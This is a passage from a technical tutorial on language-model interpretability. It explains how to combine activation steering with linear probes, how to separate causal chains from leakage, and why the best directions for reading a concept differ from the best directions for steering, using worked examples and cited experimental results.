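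A choice between two fixed answers is therefore the best first readout for a combined test, with generated text as a further check. Similarly, in a classification task, Walsh and Barkett compared the log-probabilities of the two permitted labels instead of parsing the model's answers, which often included extra text.

### How a push on A reaches B

The effect of a small push on later layers depends on the Jacobian, J. This is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number of the later hidden state changes per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. Adding αv_A to the earlier state changes the later state by about αJv_A, so

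change in B's score ≈ α w_B·(J v_A).

Suppose the hidden states in the driving example have two numbers, the first for rain and the second for a wet road. Let v_A = (1, 0), α = 2 and J = [[1, 0], [0.8, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. Then Jv_A = (1, 0.8), and the later state changes by (2, 1.6). The layers in between add 0.8 units of wet road for each unit of rain. With w_B = (0, 1), B's score rises by 1.6. If the output weights are (0.5, 1.5), the logit difference rises by 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 3.4.

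B changes here even though v_A and w_B are perpendicular. Steering along one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the hidden state along the other at the steered layer, but later layers can still compute one from the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in real models. When the researchers ablated either of two directions they had constructed to be perpendicular, later hidden states also changed along the other.

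An experimenter can also calculate the output's response from the early layer by multiplying the output weights by Jᵀ. In the example, Jᵀ(0.5, 1.5) = (1.7, 1.5), and its dot product with the push (2, 0) is again 3.4. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies this idea to single tokens with a Jacobian averaged over many texts. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the resulting directions can be used for both reading and steering, and that in a standard transformer they work in a continuous band of middle layers. Averaging can mislead if the model infers wet roads only in some contexts, because the mean Jacobian would then show a moderate effect that occurs in none of them.

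The formula is a first-order approximation, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the Jacobian describes a model only locally. Shafran and Geva tested how far such approximations hold by pushing hidden states in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128. The predicted size of the change in the next-token distribution closely tracked the observed size. This is encouraging, but predicting the total change well does not guarantee predicting the small part along w_B well.

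Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report similar results for attribution patching, a first-order shortcut. It estimates the effect of replacing each attention head from two forward passes and one backward pass, without running the model separately for each replacement. The estimates correlate strongly with the measured effects in many cases, but less strongly in the first and last layers. The combined test doesn't require computing J, because running the model with and without steering measures the actual change, including whatever the formula leaves out.

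The Jacobian also shows which tokens steering can affect. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) writes the Jacobian between two tokens as a sum over all computational paths that connect them, and these paths never run backwards through the text. Steering at "night" therefore cannot change B's score at the earlier token "rained", and any apparent change there means the code has an error.

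### Geometric leakage

Part of the change in B's score may involve no computation. Each block in a transformer adds its output to the running total, so, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) notes, the Jacobian of a layer is the identity matrix I plus the derivative of what that layer computes. For two layers with derivatives D₁ and D₂, the product is

(I + D₂)(I + D₁) = I + D₁ + D₂ + D₂D₁.

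However many layers there are, one term is always I, which carries the push forward unchanged. The change in B's score therefore has two parts:

α w_B·(J v_A) = α w_B·v_A + α w_B·((J − I)v_A).

The first part, α w_B·v_A, is geometric leakage. It appears whenever B's probe overlaps with the steering direction, even if the intervening layers do nothing. The second part comes from the model's computation.

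Suppose B's probe responds somewhat to rain as well as to wetness, so that w_B = (0.3, 1). (This example skips normalization because dividing w_B by its length, 1.04, would shrink both parts equally.) B's score now rises by 0.3 × 2 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.2, of which 0.6 is leakage. If the model's layers computed nothing, the score would still rise by 0.6, and an experimenter who had not calculated the leakage might conclude that the model infers wet roads from rain.

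The calculation takes one dot product. Dunefsky and Cohan define the "coupling coefficient" from one vector y₁ to another y₂ as y₁·y₂ divided by the squared length of y₁. This gives the same quantity per unit of steering, and from v_A to w_B it is 0.3. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a theoretical model, where changing one feature has closer to the intended effect when feature directions overlap less.

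Subtracting the leakage can underestimate the computed part if later layers erase some of the push. Suppose they halve the rain component, so that J = [[0.5, 0], [0.8, 1]]. B's score rises by 1.9, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 1.3, although the model added 1.6 along the wetness component. The estimate is 0.3 too low because erasing rain also lowers the slanted probe's score. Removing the rain component from w_B before the experiment avoids this error but may discard some real information about the road.

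Another remedy is to steer at one token and read B at a later one. The running total carries a vector forward only at its own token, so the identity term disappears between different tokens. Attention can still copy the rain component from the first token to the later one, and B's probe may respond to the copy.

The choice of geometry can also reduce overlap. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents as a joint account of probing and steering. The method transforms hidden states by a matrix A⁻ᵀ and output weights by a matrix A, which leaves every dot product between them, and hence every logit, unchanged. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a concept's direction in this space should leave the probability of an unrelated concept unchanged. But Lee and colleagues point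 out that the formulation covers only the final hidden state, just before the logits. Readings of B in the middle layers therefore need their own leakage check.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness (how fully they change the target property) and selectivity (how little they change other properties). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64, and one that does nothing scores 0 despite its perfect selectivity. Under this scoring, any change in B counts against an attempt to steer A. That makes sense at the steered layer, but a change in B a few layers later may be the inference that the combined test is meant to find.

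### Four possible outcomes

Setting aside the direction and size of the changes, a combined test has four possible outcomes, and each has several explanations.

| B's score | Output | Simplest reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | A affects the output through B | A affects B and the output separately; B's change is leakage; A changes a third variable that affects both; steering has disrupted the model generally |
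| Moves | Does not move | The model infers B but does not use it in this task | B's change is leakage; effects through B and around it cancel; the effect appears only in later tokens |
| Does not move | Moves | A affects the output without B | The probe misses B, or reads it at the wrong layer or token; v_A raises the logit of the answer directly |
| Does not move | Does not move | The model does not use A in this task | The push is too weak or fades; v_A predicts A but is not the direction the model uses; another copy of A makes up for the change |

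Two effects can cancel if their output weights have opposite signs. In the worked example, weights of (0.8, −1) give 0.8 × 2 − 1 × 1.6 = 0, so the output does not change even though the model uses both rain and the wet road. Repeating the test on varied prompts helps, since two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly in all of them.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgment, tried a different way to tell whether two variables act separately. It steered along two directions at layers 5 and 10, then swapped the order. The order made an average difference of 0.719, compared with 0.915 for random pairs of directions, and the paper takes this as a sign of independent pathways. The evidence is thin, because the result is about 1.5 standard deviations below the random average and roughly 8 in 100 random pairs depended on order even less. A low value also wouldn't show whether either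 variable affects the output through the other.

### Separating a chain from parallel effects

Steering A alone cannot show that the output changed because B did. Three possible sets of output weights illustrate why, with v_A, α, J and w_B = (0, 1) unchanged from the worked example.

| How A reaches the output | Output weights | Rise in B | Rise in output | Rise in output with B clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
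| Around B only | (1.7, 0) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Both ways | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Through B only | (0, 2.125) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0 |

Steering A by 2 produces identical readings in all three models. Changing the strength or sign of the steering scales both readings by the same factor, so it doesn't distinguish the models. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either.

Clamping B resolves the ambiguity. The experimenter steers A as before but holds B's component at its value from the unsteered run, so the later state changes by (2, 0) instead of (2, 1.6). In the original model, the output then rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the other 2.4 of the earlier 3.4 increase must have passed through B. About 71% of the effect of rain on the answer therefore goes through the wet road, and the rest might reflect visibility.

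The reverse experiment leaves A alone and sets B to the value it had in the steered run. In the original model this raises the output by 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, which agrees with the first calculation. The two results can differ in a real network, for instance if a wet road matters more to the answer when it is also raining. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses this second kind of intervention. It replaces a single component with its value from a paired prompt and checks whether changing that one number flips the answer from yes to no.

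A probe that leaks also gives the wrong answer here. If the experimenter clamps the score of w_B = (0.3, 1) to its unsteered value, this subtracts about (0.61, 2.02) from the change in the later state, which removes some of the rain and more wetness than steering added. The output now rises by only 0.07, so 98% of the effect appears to pass through the wet road. The experimenter can subtract leakage from the score, but when the same probe supplies the direction for clamping, the error is larger and much harder to notice.

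The layer at which B is clamped also matters. If the clamp is applied too early, later layers can recompute B from A, much as later layers of BERT recovered parts of speech that Elazar and colleagues had removed. If it is applied too late, the model may already have used B and stored the result elsewhere in the hidden state. In both cases the experiment underestimates how much of A's effect passes through B. The safest choice is to clamp B at every layer and token from the point where probes can first detect it, which requires a good direction for each layer.

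### The argument for pairing

The case for combining steering with probes has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A probe can predict B accurately even if the model never uses B.
2. Steering A and measuring only the output can show that the push affects the answer, but not how.
3. If the model infers B from A, steering A should move B's score at later layers in the predicted direction, by more than leakage would.
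4. If the model then uses B to choose its answer, clamping B should remove part of the change in the output.
5. Therefore, steering A while reading and clamping B can support claims about how a model uses information that neither probing nor steering alone could support.

Few researchers would dispute that probes are poor evidence that a model uses information, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a line of research on interventions that goes "beyond probes altogether". The combined test still uses a probe, but to measure the result of an intervention. Because the experimenter caused the change, a correlation in the training texts can't by itself explain why the probe's score moved. Such a correlation could, however, let the score move even if B, the variable the probe is meant to measure, didn't change.

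The second premise is true, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model, as long as steering away from rain reliably produces "fast". How the model gets from rain to speed matters when the prompt changes. If the journey is in a dry tunnel, a model that uses rain to infer a wet road, and the wet road to infer speed, should respond less to rain, whereas a model that directly associates "rain" with "slowly" should respond as before.

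The third premise is the most vulnerable, because the probe was trained to detect B in natural hidden states and steering may produce states unlike any of them. A high score for a wet road might then not reflect any information about roads. Steering at moderate strengths reduces this problem, and a second probe fitted on different texts can help detect it, but neither rules it out.

Steering might also change other scores through association rather than inference. Rain, umbrellas, clouds and wet roads appear in similar texts, so steering towards rain might raise all their scores together, and reading ten such variables wouldn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. A stricter test is to read a variable that usually accompanies A but shouldn't in this prompt. For example, if the driver is in a dry tunnel, steering towards rain should barely change the score for a wet road. If the model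 merely associates the two, the score would rise anyway.

The fourth premise may fail if the model represents B redundantly, since clamping one of two copies may leave the output unchanged. *Rule vs. Consequence* reports a similar result with ablation. Steering along its two directions changed the model's moral judgments, but ablating them had almost no selective effect, so the paper claims only that the directions are sufficient to change judgments, not that they are necessary. A large drop after clamping is therefore good evidence for a route through B if the direction is clean, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence against one.

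### Is the combination "strictly stronger"?

Walsh and Barkett write that readout and steering together are "a strictly stronger test than either alone", referring to reading and steering the same variable. In one sense this is true, because some directions pass only one of the two tests. In their own experiment, the probe generalised to new prompts, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's bets. Steering excludes directions that the model doesn't respond to, and probing excludes directions that change the answer without carrying any information about A, such as one that only raises the logit of "slowly".

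Passing both tests shows that a direction carries information about A and can affect the output, but not that it affects the output because of A. In the earlier example of verb agreement, the direction (0.86, 0.51) passed both tests for the subject's number, although the model used only the number of the nearest noun. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* objects to the standard practice of detecting and steering because a merely correlated direction can change behaviour if the push is large enough.

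Failure also becomes harder to interpret as more tests are added. Suppose a probe misses a real representation 10% of the time and steering misses a real effect 30% of the time. If these errors are independent, a combined test that requires both results to be positive rejects 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% of the cases it should accept. Although passing both tests is stronger evidence that the model uses A than passing one, failing the combined test is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

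The opposing view is that researchers should compare methods by how often editing a feature produces the intended behaviour and how much coherence the text loses, and treat probe accuracy as secondary. This makes good sense when the aim is to choose a steering method, because users see the output, and a very accurate probe can supply a direction that steers badly.

The view leaves out too much to explain how a model uses information. The three models in the clamping table respond identically when an experimenter steers A, so they have the same intervention success, but the entire effect goes through the wet road in one model and none of it does in another. Clamping is also an intervention, and its result also appears in the output, as a defender could point out. But to clamp B, the experimenter has to know which direction carries it and what value it had before steering, and a probe supplies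 both.

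## Why the best direction for reading is often not the best for steering

The combined test needs one direction for steering A and another for reading B. A direction that separates two groups of hidden states well, as a probe requires, can be bad at moving a state from one group towards the other, as steering requires, and vice versa. Training a logistic probe for each concept therefore may not give a good direction for steering A, although steering methods often do reuse a probe's direction.

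### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and both average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the two numbers vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The classes differ by half a standard deviation in the first number and two standard deviations in the second, so a good probe should rely mostly on the second.

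The Fisher discriminant works out how much to rely on each. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and records elsewhere how the numbers vary together. The discriminant is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4).

It lies about 41 degrees from Δμ. To compare the two as probes, divide the gap between the average scores of the classes by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

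separation = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

The mean difference has a separation of 2/√4.25 = 0.97, and the discriminant has a separation of 4.25/√4.25 = 2.06. If the scores are normally distributed, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.93. No other direction has a higher separation than the discriminant. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression also finds the discriminant direction if it has enough examples.

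Steering has a different aim, which is to make the activation for a false statement look like one for a true statement. Adding (1, 1) moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one. A push of the same length along the discriminant adds about (0.09, 1.41). This barely changes the first number and moves the second by 2.8 standard deviations instead of 2, so the result looks like neither class.

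Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do. If the output readout is 3 times the first number, the mean difference raises it by 3 and the discriminant by only 0.26. If it is 3 times the second number, the mean difference still raises it by 3, but the discriminant raises it by 4.2. A model could well rely on the first number despite its large variance, because the rest of the hidden state may encode the source of that variation, which would let later layers subtract it. The covariance explains why the two directions differ, but we need an experiment to find out which one steers better.

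### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting decoders of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a filter, which is a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. A filter can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue, because it may give large weights to places that contain only noise.

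*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, gives a small example in which one measurement equals the signal minus some noise, (s − n), and another equals the noise alone, n. The best filter is (1, 1), because adding the measurements cancels the noise and leaves s. But the pattern is (1, 0), because only the first measurement changes when s rises by 1.

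If the two measurements are a hidden state and n is some other concept, steering by 1 along the pattern raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the filter, (1, 1), raises s by 2 but has the side effect of raising n by 1.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the measurements turns it into the pattern, up to a scale factor. If s and n are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix is [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 0). In the truth example, Σ times the discriminant (0.25, 4) gives back (1, 1). The formula properly uses the covariance Σ_h of all the hidden states, including the difference between the classes, but Sadeghi and Becker show that the result still points along Δμ:

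Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ,

where π is the share of texts in class 1. With equal classes the factor is 1 + 0.25 × 4.25 = 2.06, and the pattern is (2.06, 2.06). The Fisher discriminant is thus a filter and the mean difference is its pattern.

A pattern still reflects correlations in the experimenter's texts. In the verb-agreement example, the mean difference for the subject's number also contained the number of the nearest noun, because the two usually matched. Converting a filter into a pattern removes the weights that only cancel noise, but it can't remove a confounding concept from the data.

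### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives a related account. It describes a concept by counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for male and female, and defines two directions for the concept. One is among the output vectors, which are the rows of the matrix that produces the logits, and the other is among the hidden states that this matrix multiplies. The paper proves that the direction among the output vectors corresponds to linear probing and the direction among the hidden states to steering.

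The causal inner product relates the two through the change of coordinates described earlier, which multiplies output vectors by a matrix A and hidden states by A⁻ᵀ. In the new coordinates, a single direction serves for both measurement and intervention. If u is the measurement direction in the original coordinates and v the steering direction, then Au = A⁻ᵀv up to scale, and so

v = AᵀA u.

The matrix AᵀA therefore turns a reading direction into a steering direction, just as the covariance turns a filter into a pattern. For example, if A = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]], then AᵀA has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal. It turns the reading direction (0.25, 4) into the steering direction (1, 1), and both become (0.5, 2) in the new coordinates. This A was chosen to match the earlier example. In a real model, A depends on the output vectors, and AᵀA need not equal the covariance of hidden states within any class.

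The model's predictions cannot establish everything this account assumes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes that the output probabilities stay the same for any invertible matrix A, so something else has to determine A. Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical number can. This makes perpendicularity part of the definition, and the experimenter has to judge beforehand which concepts are separable.

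Experiments on LLaMA-2 supported the approach, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both this work and a follow-up, finds that the reported perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The cosine similarity between two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02, so near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence that a geometry has captured separate concepts. The formulation also covers only the final hidden state, so it gives a reason to expect two different directions at a middle layer but no ready way to calculate one from the other.

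### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

AxBench allows a broad comparison because it uses the same direction for both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

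| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well. For the sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning, choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

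The near-tie in detection is limited evidence that the two probes are equally good, because an easy test can't reveal much difference between good probes. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary alone. The steering scores are also low in absolute terms, and prompting beat every method that edited hidden states.

A single direction can work for both reading and steering, at least for the concepts tested with ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 for both jobs at once, using the direction's own detection scores to set the strength of the push and rewarding pushes that made texts containing the concept more probable. The resulting direction detected concepts about as well as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well. Ordinary probe training doesn't find such a direction. Training a direction on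 outputs isn't sufficient either, since the supervised steering vector was trained directly to make texts containing the concept more probable and had the worst steering score in the table.

### A continuous family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment gives a closer look at the difference, because they tested a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference. Their models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all chat versions. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker calculated

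w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

for 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself. Adding λI adds the same amount λ to every variance. When λ is large, this addition swamps the differences between the variances and the direction approaches Δμ. A small λ keeps the differences and gives a direction close to the discriminant. The unit of λ is τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 2.125 in the truth example.

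| λ | Angle from Δμ in the truth example | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 41° | 2.06 |
| τ | 24° | 1.50 |
| 10τ | 5° | 1.04 |
| ∞ (mean difference) | 0° | 0.97 |

In the toy example, the best probe has λ = 0 because the variances are known exactly. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the experiment used fewer texts than that to estimate Σ. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, so λ must be positive.

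The experiment compares directions at the same level of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions don't change. They then estimated every other direction's effect at the strength that caused the same divergence as a moderate push along Δμ. Without this step, a direction could look better at steering only because it disturbed the model more.

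For truthfulness, the steering effect was how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the best false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. The table gives effects as multiples of the effect of steering with the mean difference. "Tuned λ" means the λ that steered best on one held-out set, which was then tested on another. Results in parentheses come from a control with matched texts, described below.

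| Concept and model | Probing best at | Steering best at | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 (0.29) | 1.01 (1.04) |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 (0.19) | 1.10 (1.08) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 (1.30) | 1.07 (1.87) |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 (0.22) | 1.31 (1.03) |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 (0.34) | 1.56 (1.31) |
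| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 (0.54) | 1.27 (0.99) |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model and found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect. Layers of the same model are far from independent, so this is weaker evidence than 59 separate confirmations, but it makes it implausible that the pattern is due to an unlucky choice of layer.

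In Gemma, the mean-difference direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering along it changed the model's answers. An experimenter who discarded directions that perform poorly as probes would have missed one that works for steering.

The filter-and-pattern argument predicts this result if behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. A direction's effect, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect, should then equal its cosine similarity with Δμ multiplied by how many times stronger a push the budget allows along it. At λ = τ, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the allowed pushes were 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, the predicted effect was 0.33 and the measured effect was 0.25. Across the 14 directions, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.91 or higher in every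 row. The fit was worse in Gemma, where the predictions were too low throughout, and for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where the part of the push perpendicular to Δμ also had an effect.

### How stable is the steering optimum?

For sentiment, a direction between the extremes steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. Most of this gain came from a mismatch between texts, so it is not a strong reason to search for an intermediate direction. The directions came from hidden states after up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much worse than before. A plausible reason is that the mean difference from long reviews contained features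 irrelevant to the prompts, and the covariance adjustment removed some of them.

The matched control for truthfulness also dropped an instruction from the steering prompt. This cut the effect of Gemma's mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratio of 1.87 is mostly due to the mean difference's weaker effect. The best λ for truthfulness changed with the layer. At the main layer, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference, but one did at several other layers of LLaMA and Qwen.

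Rotating the hidden state towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, gave the same order of probing and steering in the four cases where rotation could reach the budget. The finding that probing and steering favour different regions is therefore solid for these models and concepts, but the exact best λ depends on the set-up.

The separation was less clear for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and calculated directions for this concept by comparing the questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts with the rest. Steering along the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where their wrong answers had been consistent. The probe direction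 produced fewer abstentions than the mean difference in LLaMA but worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma. The models already declined to answer most questions in the "unknown" class, so the directions may largely represent a tendency to abstain.

All these experiments measured how much steering changed the odds or rate of an answer, mostly at one layer per model. The side effect on neutral sentences may differ from that on the task itself.

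### Moving directions between models

Reading and steering directions also transform differently when an experimenter moves them from one model to another. Suppose a linear map M predicts the second model's hidden states from the first's, and a linear map N predicts the first's from the second's. A steering vector δ in the first model becomes Mδ in the second. A probe w has to keep giving the same score, so its score for a hidden state h of the second model should be w·(Nh). This equals (Nᵀw)·h, so the probe becomes Nᵀw.

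For example, if the second model stores the first number at twice the scale, then M = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and N = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]]. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) as a push and (0.5, 1) as a probe. Because the stored number is twice as large, the first entry of the push must double to have the same effect, and the first entry of the probe must halve to give the same reading.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text for every ordered pair of their three models, which gave twelve cases across two concepts. Probes transferred to the second model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of that model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller percentage than the probe did.

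However, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. A share of at least 0.8 counted as strong and one below 0.5 as weak, and most steering shares fell in between. One case met the criteria for a probe that transfers well and a steering direction that doesn't, and in two cases both transferred well. The comparison also understates how much the probes lost in transfer, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation between classes. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, which may explain part of the loss in steering. The results only weakly suggest that models share ways of reading a concept more than ways of changing it.

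Choosing the right rule made a clearer difference when Sadeghi and Becker transferred a probe into Gemma. The probe kept at least 86% of its above-chance performance with the correct rule, but at most 17% when they transferred it as if it were a steering vector.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The covariance of hidden states describes the texts, but steering also depends on what the remaining layers do with a push. Shafran and Geva describe this with three quantities whose product approximates the effect of a small push v on the probability of a concept's words:

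change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Suppose a model can answer "green", "blue" or "red" with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the concept is green. An experimenter uses the Jacobian to find that a push of size 1 would add 2, 0 and 1 to the three logits.

Capacity is the probability-weighted standard deviation of these logit changes, which is 0.78 here. It would be zero if all the logits rose equally, since a shared increase doesn't change the softmax output. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the concept's words, so here it is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40. It is largest at q = 0.5 and small when the words are already very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the probability-weighted correlation between the logit changes (2, 0, 1) and the vector (1, 0, 0) that marks the concept's words, which is 0.83. The product of the three is 0.26, so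 a push of 0.1 should raise the probability of "green" by about 0.026, close to the exact increase of 0.027.

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Capacity was concentrated in effectively 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, depending on the model, and these directions varied with the context. Mean differences had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than linear probes.

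This agrees with the other experiment. The budget allows the probe-like direction to be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which implies that the mean difference changes neutral predictions roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much per unit of push. But Sadeghi and Becker had already removed this difference by fixing the side effect, and for truthfulness their best probes still steered far less. Low capacity can therefore be only part of the problem. The rest must come from pushes that change the output in ways unrelated to the concept, which is closer to low alignment.

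Context limits what steering along any direction can do. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%, and random directions showed the same tendency. The best direction for a concept also varied with context. In most models, the best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context had only 10% to 40% of the alignment of the local one.

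Shafran and Geva tested how much each quantity matters by steering with mean differences in 16,000 web texts and grouping the results by whether the quantity was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the increase in the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could make its words less likely.

In one example, the experimenters steered towards green at different tokens of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. The estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last token. An experimenter who steers only at the last token might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the colour.

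Shafran and Geva then tried to make linear probes better at steering. They averaged the model's sensitivity over many texts and token positions, kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and trained a probe that had to stay within them. The median steering scores of these "causal probes" were higher than those of ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on directions that help a little with detection and hardly affect the output. However, the improvement mostly brought probes up to the level of the plain mean difference, which often steered about as well and is much easier to compute.

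### A direction for A and a direction for B

For steering A, the mean difference is the best default. It steered better than an ordinary probe on average across the 500 AxBench concepts, had more capacity across 50 concepts in models from four families, and was close to the best direction for truthfulness at a fixed side effect. The texts used to compute it should resemble the test prompts and differ as little as possible except in A. If most rainy texts in the sample also mention wet roads, the mean difference for rain will include wetness, and steering along it will change B directly. Using pairs of texts that differ only in whether it rained avoids this.

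Testing a few values of λ from about 10τ upwards is reasonable, but choosing the value that changes the answer most is risky. A search over directions can find one that raises the logit of "slowly" without representing rain, and its success would then be weak evidence about how the model uses rain. Using ReFT-r1 or causal probes for A carries the same risk, because both select directions partly for their effect on the output. A direction chosen from labelled hidden states alone gives a fairer test.

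A regularised discriminant with λ near τ, or a well-regularised logistic probe, is usually better for reading B. Either probe should score the same kind of token it was trained on. When Sadeghi and Becker applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

A discriminant can also reduce geometric leakage, because it discounts A if A varies within the classes of B. But if A and B almost always occur together in the training texts, the discriminant can make leakage much worse. Suppose the rain component is 1 when it rains and −1 when it doesn't, and the wetness component is 1 for wet roads and −1 for dry ones, plus independent noise with variance 0.5. Each probe is scaled so that its weight on wetness is 1. The table shows how much adding 2 to the rain component raises each probe's score for a wet road when the layers compute nothing.

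| Training texts for B | Leakage with the mean difference | Leakage with the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in 60% of wet-road texts and 40% of dry-road texts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rain in 95% of wet-road texts and 5% of dry-road texts | 1.8 | 4.7 |

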